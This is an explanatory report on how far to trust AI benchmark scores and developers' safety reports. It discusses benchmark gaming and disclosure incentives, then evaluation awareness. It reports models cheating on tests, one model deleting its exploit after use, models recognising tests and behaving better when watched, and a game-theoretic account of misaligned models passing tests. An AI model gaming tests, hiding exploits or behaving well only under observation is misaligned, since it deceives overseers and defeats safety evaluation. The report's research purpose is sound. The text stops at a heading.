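Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured the tendency to cheat more directly by building versions of common benchmarks that models can pass only by cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. Quality and gaming ability would then be positively correlated, which helps readers who want to rank models. But impossible tasks encourage cheating more than ordinary tests do, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary tests. The rates may also be out of date, since the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models reportedly cheat much less on complex tasks.

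A transcript won't show that a model remembered an answer from training. Reviewers can also miss deliberate concealment when they read one. For example, Wang and colleagues mention an Anthropic model that deleted its exploit after using it. They argue that automatic monitors are unreliable and that test owners should look for weaknesses before anyone runs the test.

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that its program could score highly on eight well-known tests of AI agents without solving a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of the tests, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last. A common fault was that the tested program and the grader weren't properly separated, so the program could influence its own score. The team's later paper covers ten benchmarks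 and lists 219 flaws.

Those scores show how much inflation is possible, or in the earlier model's terms, how manipulable the tests are. They don't show how inflated any published score is. The Berkeley team designed its tool to look for exploits and let it study each benchmark's code, and most developers' models have not searched for exploits this way. The danger is greatest where a few developers' models find the exploits and others don't. Many of the faults can be repaired. Wang and colleagues' tool also proposes fixes, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10% on four benchmarks with sound basic designs.

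### Unpublished attempts on Chatbot Arena

Inspecting a model or its transcripts won't reveal whether its developer tested many versions and published only one score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LM Arena. Between January and March 2025, they sampled comparisons between anonymous models on the site and traced unreleased versions to the companies behind them. They found 27 from Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from universities. The site had an unannounced policy of letting some developers test privately and publish only the score they liked.

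To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models in between. The 17-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, so a developer that publishes only the higher score is reporting a gain due to chance.

We can extend this to Meta's 27 versions. If the margins are the usual 95% margins of error, each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points due to chance. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average, while a developer with a single entry would get no such boost. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

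Real versions also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. In another trial, two different versions of a model scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may be a true improvement, and customers benefit if they get the higher-scoring version, but Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that they would. Yann LeCun said that Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks, which suggests that at least some Llama 4 customers didn't get the higher-scoring version. He also said that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Branford and Kraft. The further claim that Meta trained Llama 4 on paraphrased test questions remains an allegation.

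Each private entry also gives its developer more of the questions that users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. They trained a model three times with the same budget but different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. Its results on other tasks improved little, so most of this gain doesn't reflect general ability.

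Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the count of private versions and the identical-copy experiment don't depend on anyone's judgement. Together they are some of the best evidence that some developers have more opportunity than others to inflate a score.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. The next month, a contractor for Epoch AI revealed in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known who was paying. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

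OpenAI's access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions did more damage to the score's credibility. Besiroglu pointed to OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on them and to a set of problems held back for independent checks, but Epoch AI had not yet put that set together. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that it didn't explain who owned the data or who could see it when it announced the partnership in December.

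Readers doubted the result because OpenAI could have gamed it and they had no way to check. Even if OpenAI kept a promise not to train on the test, it could have inflated its score by using the test to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI lost credibility because of an arrangement it had made itself, even if it did nothing wrong.

The later results on FrontierMath's hardest tier, described above, make it unlikely that OpenAI's access to the benchmark explains its newer models' scores. They don't show how o3 reached 25%, because that score came from a different model and a different set of problems. *Benchmark Contamination* also points out that a held-out test prevents only the inflation caused by contamination, and that readers may still be unable to interpret the score if the developer doesn't report what software surrounded the model and how much effort went into getting its best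 performance.

### One discount for everyone?

Applying the same discount to every model's score works best when comparing leading models on an old, widely known test. The leading models in the GSM1k study all had small drops, so their ranking would have changed little. The study of 47 older public models found that contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts and rarely changed the ranking. OpenAI's memory probe found contamination in all three developers' models. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both the older and the newer ExploitBench tasks.

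In other cases, applying the same discount to every model's score can be badly wrong. In the GSM1k study, some of the lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, and results differed between model families. Correcting for memorized answers moved Baidu's model from first to last among four newer models. On Chatbot Arena, some developers had many more attempts than others. These examples show that a developer's reputation, a model's age and access to the test can all matter when estimating how inflated a score is. They don't prove that inflation varies more today than it used to, because researchers tend to investigate suspicious cases.

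Measured drops vary more than inflation does, because part of their variation is sampling error. Suppose the drops in a group of models are spread evenly between zero and eight points, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3. If sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example, subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.6 for inflation itself. That is a little below the two points assumed earlier. A spread of two points hardly mattered among models of widely varying quality but cut R² to 0.5 among close rivals. A buyer screening a wide field can therefore use one discount for every model. But a buyer choosing between two models a point or two apart would do better to run both on new questions from the intended job, with enough questions to detect a difference that small.

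## Judging a developer's own safety report

Hardly any reader can check a developer's test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so most have only the system card to rely on. The questions are often secret, few people can grade the answers, and the developer may have tested a version without the safeguards that customers get. Benchmark scores are easier to check, because a buyer who doubts one can run the model on new questions.

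A benchmark score usually comes from a test that somebody else designed, but for a system card the developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model, which results to publish and how to word them. Readers often have no score to discount, so they have to judge the wording and omissions instead. Economists have one theory about wording and another about omissions, and the two reach nearly opposite conclusions.

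### Claims that nobody can check

Some statements in a system card are easy to make and hard to check, such as a claim that the testing was thorough or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Economists call this *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can convey information, but only in broad categories, and that it conveys more when the speaker and listener want similar things.

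For example, suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer wants readers to overestimate it by ten points but no more, because a bigger error would cause trouble later. The developer can then credibly say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 30. Readers who hear "low" estimate 15, and readers who hear "high" estimate 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers with less safe models prefer "low", and those with safer models prefer "high". No developer gains by lying, but readers who hear "high" can't tell whether the model is at 31 or 99.

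If the developer wants readers to overestimate by 25 points or more, even these two categories stop being informative. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the extreme case, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and talk conveys no more than babbling. Developers' and regulators' interests aren't that opposed, since neither wants a disaster. A safety claim that takes no effort to make deserves more weight when the developer itself would suffer from being wrong than when the harm would fall mostly on other people.

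System cards mix claims that take no effort to fake with results that take some. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders who find bigger lies harder to tell. Nearly all of them exaggerate and readers discount their claims accordingly, so a truthful sender looks worse than it is, as in signal jamming. The easier it is to lie, the more senders make the highest possible claim, and readers can't tell those senders apart.

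### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose a developer can't falsify a result and can only publish it or keep quiet. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that firms in this position should end up disclosing everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning. The firm with the best news publishes it, so readers infer that a silent firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then publishes too, and so on.

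Suppose developers' safety results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. If only developers with results above 90 publish, the rest average 45, so a developer with a 60 gains by publishing. Once everyone above 45 publishes, the rest average 22.5, and developers between 22.5 and 45 have reason to publish too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, stops only at the worst possible result.

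The expectation that every developer will disclose its results depends on publication being free. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If publishing costs a developer as much as a ten-point drop in readers' estimate of its safety would, developers with results below 20 don't publish, and readers rate them at 10.

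Security risks and trade secrets are costs of this kind. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost should depend on the information being disclosed. It surely does for tests of dangerous abilities, because a transcript of a model successfully planning an attack may show readers how to carry one out, while a transcript of a failed attempt reveals little. A developer may be right to withhold transcripts for security reasons, but a reader should still treat the withholding as some evidence that the model is dangerous.

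Readers must also draw the right conclusion when a developer leaves something out, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders published good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender disclosed nothing, and the senders guessed this accurately. People who read system cards get little feedback, because they rarely learn what a developer left out.

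### When readers don't know whether a result exists

A developer that says nothing about a test may be hiding a bad result or may never have run it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

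Suppose half of all developers have no result for a certain test. The other half have results spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers with poor results can now hide among those that have none. At some cut-off T, a developer does equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet, so T must equal readers' estimate for a silent developer. If p is the share of developers without a result,

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

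The numerator adds the average scores of two groups, each weighted by its share of all developers. Models from developers with no result average 50, and models from developers hiding a result average T/2. The denominator is the share of all developers that are silent. When p is one half, T is about 41.

| Share of developers with no result | Developers hide results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
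|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| None | 0 | – |

In the first row, readers give a rating of 41 to a developer that withholds a score of 10, but only 30 to one that publishes a score of 30 on principle. They also give 41 to a developer that has no result to publish, although its models are average.

The table suggests that when a large developer's system card omits a well-known test, the omission is evidence of a bad result, because the developer very probably ran the test. Omitting an obscure test is much weaker evidence. The table also shows why a reporting rule can work without penalties, since hiding results becomes harder once readers know which tests a developer must have run.

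### What three system cards left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, looking only at benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. They judged the cards against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist they helped write. It gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each item a reader needs.

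Of 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports and seven by none. For its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it had tried to get the model's best performance, or said concretely which results would have changed its conclusion.

The missing items can matter a good deal. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Those scores came from published papers, so neither security nor trade secrets can explain why Google left them out. Google may not have thought to include them.

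Other omissions are easier to justify. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out their prompting methods because these could help attackers or have commercial value, and may leave out sample questions for security reasons or to avoid contamination. They recommend blacking out the sensitive part of a single question, such as the name of a pathogen. *STREAM* also accepts a withheld detail if an outside party vouches for it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and suggests redacting whatever isn't essential to the result.

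These were three of the most detailed reports of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare. Overall, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The scores also involve judgement, though the researchers sent their assessments to the three companies for comment before finishing them.

Less prominent models come with less detailed documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's design and test scores. Many mentioned safety testing, but few described it in depth. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the standard model-card template has no dedicated place for safety tests, which may be part of the reason.

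Developers can also stay silent about what happens after release. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned deceptive and aggressive. Microsoft never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Readers knew that something had gone wrong, so Dye's explanation doesn't fit this case, and a better one is that disclosure had drawbacks for Microsoft.

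When a safety report comes out after the model it covers, customers who adopt the model on release day must decide without the report. They can't tell whether the developer is still writing it or choosing to delay it. Smith cites a model of disclosure in which firms have a reason to wait when they expect other public news, because good news from elsewhere might let them avoid publishing their own.

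### Dangerous-ability tests run with little effort

The o3 system card shows how a test's format can hide a gain in ability. OpenAI ran o3 and its predecessor, o1, on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It used a version with one correct choice per question. Both models scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which they must pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

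Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI's choice isn't evidence of bad faith. But the choice still misled readers, in OpenAI's favor, about the one comparison that mattered. OpenAI handled another test in the same report much better, by replacing multiple choice with open-ended questions and explaining the change.

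The number of attempts matters as much as the format. A model that can do a dangerous task one time in ten will fail a single attempt 90% of the time, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A reader who knows that the developer allowed only one attempt can roughly correct for this. Without that detail, the reader can't tell whether a failure means that the model lacks the ability or that the developer didn't test enough to find it.

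Low effort is cheap and the result looks reassuring, so readers should expect it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. OpenAI wrote in the o3 report that evaluations represent a lower bound on a model's abilities. That caveat is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers how far above the bound the truth might be. A report of what the testers tried would give them some idea. (A model that notices it is being tested can also lower a result, whatever the developer does.)

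### Thresholds that change between versions

Developers set out their release thresholds in documents called safety frameworks, which they can rewrite when a result is awkward.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments between successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks. For eight of the twelve revisions studied, the developer had published some account of what it changed. For 64% of the material changes, a reader of that account couldn't have identified the specific change and its direction. For 30%, the account didn't mention the general kind of commitment involved. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

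Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. A reader who finds an unannounced change to an existing commitment should therefore expect a weakening, and by Zhu's counts would be right 82% of the time. The same guess would be right 69% of the time for announced changes, so the overall trend toward weakening is stronger evidence than the lack of an announcement.

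Some revisions made commitments harder to check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI research progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number, yet the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but didn't do so for its largest one. In its account of that revision, it did not identify 58 of 86 material changes.

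Zhu compared documents, not test results, so the study can't show that any developer loosened a threshold because a model had crossed it. Zhu also draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write these accounts may just be more enthusiastic about what they added. Another weakness is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, no human coded independently of Zhu, and the models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change. Using a different set of coding models moved the main figures by a few points but didn't reverse them.

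### Safety scores that follow general ability

A developer can publish every safety score and still give readers the wrong impression. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks track general ability. They used the word *safetywashing* for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, ability accounts for 81% of its variance. The remaining 19% includes noise as well as any difference in safety that isn't due to ability. A reader can account for this by comparing models of similar ability. If models as capable as the new one usually score 78 on a safety benchmark and the new one scores 80, only the two-point difference is evidence that it is safer, even if last year's model scored 65.

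*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results and scores how completely developers report them. It also warns that developers could use a high completeness score for safetywashing. The score measures documentation, not the rigour of the test, so a developer could score highly by fully documenting a test that consisted of one easy question. Reed and colleagues' scores have the same limit, and they would become less informative if developers began to compete on them.

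### An experiment with AI systems of hidden quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling them, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further. Honest AI developers might likewise leave the market, or stop paying for careful tests, if buyers can't tell their safety reports from misleading ones.

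Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how buyers behave in such a market. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each, judging whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Each correct decision earned 30 coins.

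Some participants learned nothing about the systems beforehand. Others saw each system's accuracy on an outside test. All the good systems had high accuracy, but so did a third of the lemons, as might happen with a gamed benchmark. The last group also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which revealed every lemon.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Random system is right | System with high test accuracy is right | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing test accuracy |
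|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (may be chance) |

The middle columns follow from the study's design. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so with six lemons, using AI should be worse than deciding alone if people can't see the accuracy figures and better if they can. Participants who saw the figures didn't use AI more often, but they chose better systems. Those who were shown nothing about the systems learned little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after every decision whether it had been correct.

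Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine lemons, where it raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions. Participants could see which system was good, but they handed over only 58% of their decisions. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as reasons. Even complete and truthful reports may therefore earn honest developers less trust than they deserve.

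The experiment had no sellers who could respond, and the researchers fixed the price and the share of lemons with high test accuracy, so it can't show whether good developers would leave the market. Gaming could also undo the benefit of partial disclosure. Suppose four of the six lemons had high test accuracy instead of two. A system with high test accuracy would then be correct about 53% of the time, and people would do slightly better on their own.

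### Reporting rules that help

Fixing tests and thresholds in advance removes the developer's choice where it does the most damage. For example, suppose a developer could use any of five reasonable test formats, each with a 60% chance of revealing a dangerous ability if the model has it. A harmless model always passes, and the reader initially thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless.

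| What the reader sees | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| One clean result, in a format fixed in advance | 29% |
| One clean result, in a format chosen after trying all five | 48% |
| Five clean results from all five formats | 1% |

The second row is barely better than no test, because a dangerous model gives at least one clean result 92% of the time. The calculation assumes that the formats miss an ability independently of one another, which makes the last row look better than it should, because a model that one format fails to catch will often get past the others too.

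Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish in advance what kind of evidence would signal a higher risk, without necessarily binding themselves to it. This seems a sensible compromise while the tests are still immature, but it works only if readers can see later changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction. California and the European Union already require developers to account for revisions to their safety frameworks, but a general explanation can satisfy both requirements. A system card could also name the version of the framework in force when testing began, so that readers could check whether a threshold changed after the results came in.

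Registering tests in advance isn't always worth the expense. In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2024) study a journal that wants to reserve its readers' limited attention for surprising results. Researchers can run an expensive study with a plan fixed in advance, which prevents them from distorting it, or a cheaper study that they can distort. If the cost to researchers of the preplanned study is low enough, the journal should require it. If not, the journal has to promise to publish more unsurprising results, or nobody will run that study.

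In their model, that promise can do more harm than the distortion. Suppose a researcher would distort a result by up to five points to get it published. If the loss to the journal from the extra dull results exceeds 5² = 25, measured in the same units as readers' squared errors, the journal does better to accept studies that researchers may have distorted. The model assumes that readers take published results at face value and that researchers can choose not to run a study.

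The second assumption matters most for AI. A regulator can require a test without rewarding the developer for running it, so the argument is weak against registering the few tests on which a release depends. It is stronger against registering exploratory work, such as an engineer spending an afternoon looking for new ways to misuse a model. If every such attempt needed a registered plan, developers would probably make fewer of them.

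Publishing all runs partly substitutes for a plan, because it shows readers what the developer tried. But few people would read hundreds of uneventful results. Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest a separate repository for unsurprising studies, which gives researchers some credit without taking up readers' attention. A developer could keep a similar public log of every safety test, with the date, model version, number of attempts and result, and discuss only the important ones in the system card.

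A minimum reporting standard makes missing results easier to interpret. If the form has a line for each test, the developer must enter a result or write "not run". The standard should also require developers to run the most important tests. Otherwise a developer that suspects a problem has a reason not to test for it. Some enforcement is necessary too, though in the model in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), higher damages for withholding make sellers disclose less often. If security concerns prevent publication, an outside reviewer can see the full evidence and publish a summary, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes.

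Readers don't need a rule to give extra weight to admissions against interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they couldn't confidently rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons. Safeguards cost money and the admission invites regulation, so a developer confident that its model was harmless would have had little reason to make it. Company managers also publish more bad news than simple models of disclosure predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for keeping quiet.

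A developer's admission that its model may have a dangerous ability is weaker evidence when the ability is also a selling point, as with Astra's cybersecurity skill. The statement "We could not rule it out" is also ambiguous, because a developer could write it either when the model did alarmingly well or when the test was too weak to settle the matter. Readers can tell which happened only if the developer publishes the result that caused the doubt.

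## When the model itself behaves differently under test

A developer can run the right tests and publish every result but still mislead readers, because its model may behave better during a test than in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds a source of distortion beyond those that developers create. A developer that games a benchmark on purpose knows that it did so, but if the model changes its behaviour during a test, even an honest developer may not know how far the published result is from the truth.

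Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real tasks. One behaves the same way in tests, while the other recognizes half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Their developers honestly report rates of 10% and 5%. If every model recognized half of its tests, readers could double each reported rate to get the true one. They can't do this when recognition varies between models by an unknown amount, for the same reason they can't correct for gaming when gaming ability varies.

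### A game between an evaluator and a model

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a model. The evaluator tests one copy of the model, sees whether it complies or misbehaves, and decides whether to release another copy into the real world. The model is either aligned, meaning it aims to comply, or misaligned, meaning it prefers to misbehave once released. Tests matter to a misaligned model only because failing one would prevent its release. The model only has to act as if it were pursuing a goal, as the cars that cheated on emissions tests did; it need not be conscious or have real desires.

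In the main example, a company gives a coding model 1,000 tests and releases it only if it writes no insecure code in any of them. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks the model is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. The table shows how informative a pass is under five assumptions about a misaligned model.

| What a misaligned model does or can recognize | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | Insecure answers in 10,000 uses, if misaligned |
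|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognizes every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognizes 99% of tests but never real use | 37% | 27% | 1,000 |
| Recognizes 1% of real uses but no tests | 100% | 50% | 100 |

The top row shows the usual argument for testing. A model that misbehaves at a fixed rate will almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tests. But a misaligned model that recognizes every test will pass them all, so the company learns nothing from the results.

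A model that can't tell tests from use has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. Its chance of passing is (1 − p)^1000, so the number of insecure answers it can expect to give customers is

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000 × p

This is largest when p is 1/1,001. The model then passes 37% of the time and, if it passes, writes insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses. A pass is therefore only moderate evidence that the model is aligned, but strong evidence that it will nearly always behave well.

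Running more tests widens this difference. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned model would misbehave more rarely and still pass 37% of the time, but customers would get about one insecure answer instead of ten. The calculation also assumes that a misaligned model gains nothing from complying in use. If complying were worth even a thousandth as much to it as misbehaving, it would do best never to misbehave. It would then behave perfectly in use, but passing would be no evidence about its aims. That would satisfy a customer who wants secure code, but would be less reassuring to a regulator who expects someone to give the model more freedom later.

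A few realistic tests are still useful when the rest are easy to recognize. A misaligned model that recognizes 99% of the tests still fails 63% of the time, because it can't tell the remaining ten or so from real use. Recognizable real use is a worse problem than recognizable tests. If 1% of real uses contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, a misaligned model can misbehave only in those and pass every test, no matter how many are added.

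All five rows assume the evaluator notices every insecure answer. If some harm is too subtle for the evaluator to recognize, a pass shows only that the model did no recognizable harm. Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and warn against relying on their results where the assumptions fail.

### How often models recognize tests

The most widely reported measure is how often a model says, in its answer or written reasoning, that it may be facing a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), however, cites the same model's system card for a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The rates presumably differ because the test scenarios did, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the developer names the test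 used.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because stated awareness of being tested was so common. Readers learned more from that refusal than they would have from a favorable result the evaluator didn't trust.

How often models adjust their behaviour under test also varies widely between developers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment in which Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognized the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it adjusted, a reported misbehaviour rate of 4% would correspond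 to a rate without adjustment of 10% for Kimi and 4.8% for DeepSeek.

Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Asking directly probably overstates how often models recognize tests on their own, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

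Counting only the answers in which a model mentions being tested probably understates how often it recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues found a signal in the internal activity of six models with downloadable weights that separated test questions from ordinary chat in every model. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did. The signal doesn't prove recognition, however, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style as well as purpose.

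### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In November 2026, the researcher peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable models on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often the models took the shortcut with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

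| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated about three-fifths as often as Fable 5.1; with it, about an eighth as often. A reader who saw only results from an obvious test would greatly overestimate the improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. The 34% rate also doesn't measure behaviour in use, because the version without the line was still a test and the model may sometimes have recognized it.

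Researchers have also changed a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity rather than telling it about the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that similar changes to open models also affected their safety behaviour, but the effect varied between models.

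Models can also behave worse under test than in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because nothing it does there has consequences. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models and found that they refused harmful requests 5.8 percentage points less often when the requests were framed as hypothetical. On one set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, chance alone would produce about seven significant effects.

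The kind of test a model thinks it faces may matter more than whether it recognizes one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, as it answered potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. A single rate of test awareness would combine these two cases, although one raises compliance and the other lowers it.

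Other researchers doubt that awareness matters much for most models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from acting on that recognition, and cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between observed and unobserved conditions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that adding or removing remarks about testing in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on the answers.

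These results seem to conflict with a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, that study found that stated awareness inflates measured safety. Part of the explanation may be that a blatantly harmful request makes a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. Refusals and remarks about testing would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Adding or removing a remark avoids this problem, but it may not change whether the model has recognized the test.

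A model can also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add certain labels to their code more often in test-like settings. Among responses whose reasoning had no detectable mention of a test, one model still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use, and another 65 points more often. The experiment does not show how common this is in models that were not trained to do it.

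The evidence doesn't support discounting every model's results by the same amount to account for evaluation awareness. Many models seem to need no discount, Fable 5.2 may need a large one, and some results may be too pessimistic. Even a reassuring result from an independent tester is hard to interpret. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would continue sabotage that was under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be the safer model, or it may be better at recognizing such tests. UK AISI cautions that evaluation awareness is increasing.

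### A penalty that hid shortcuts

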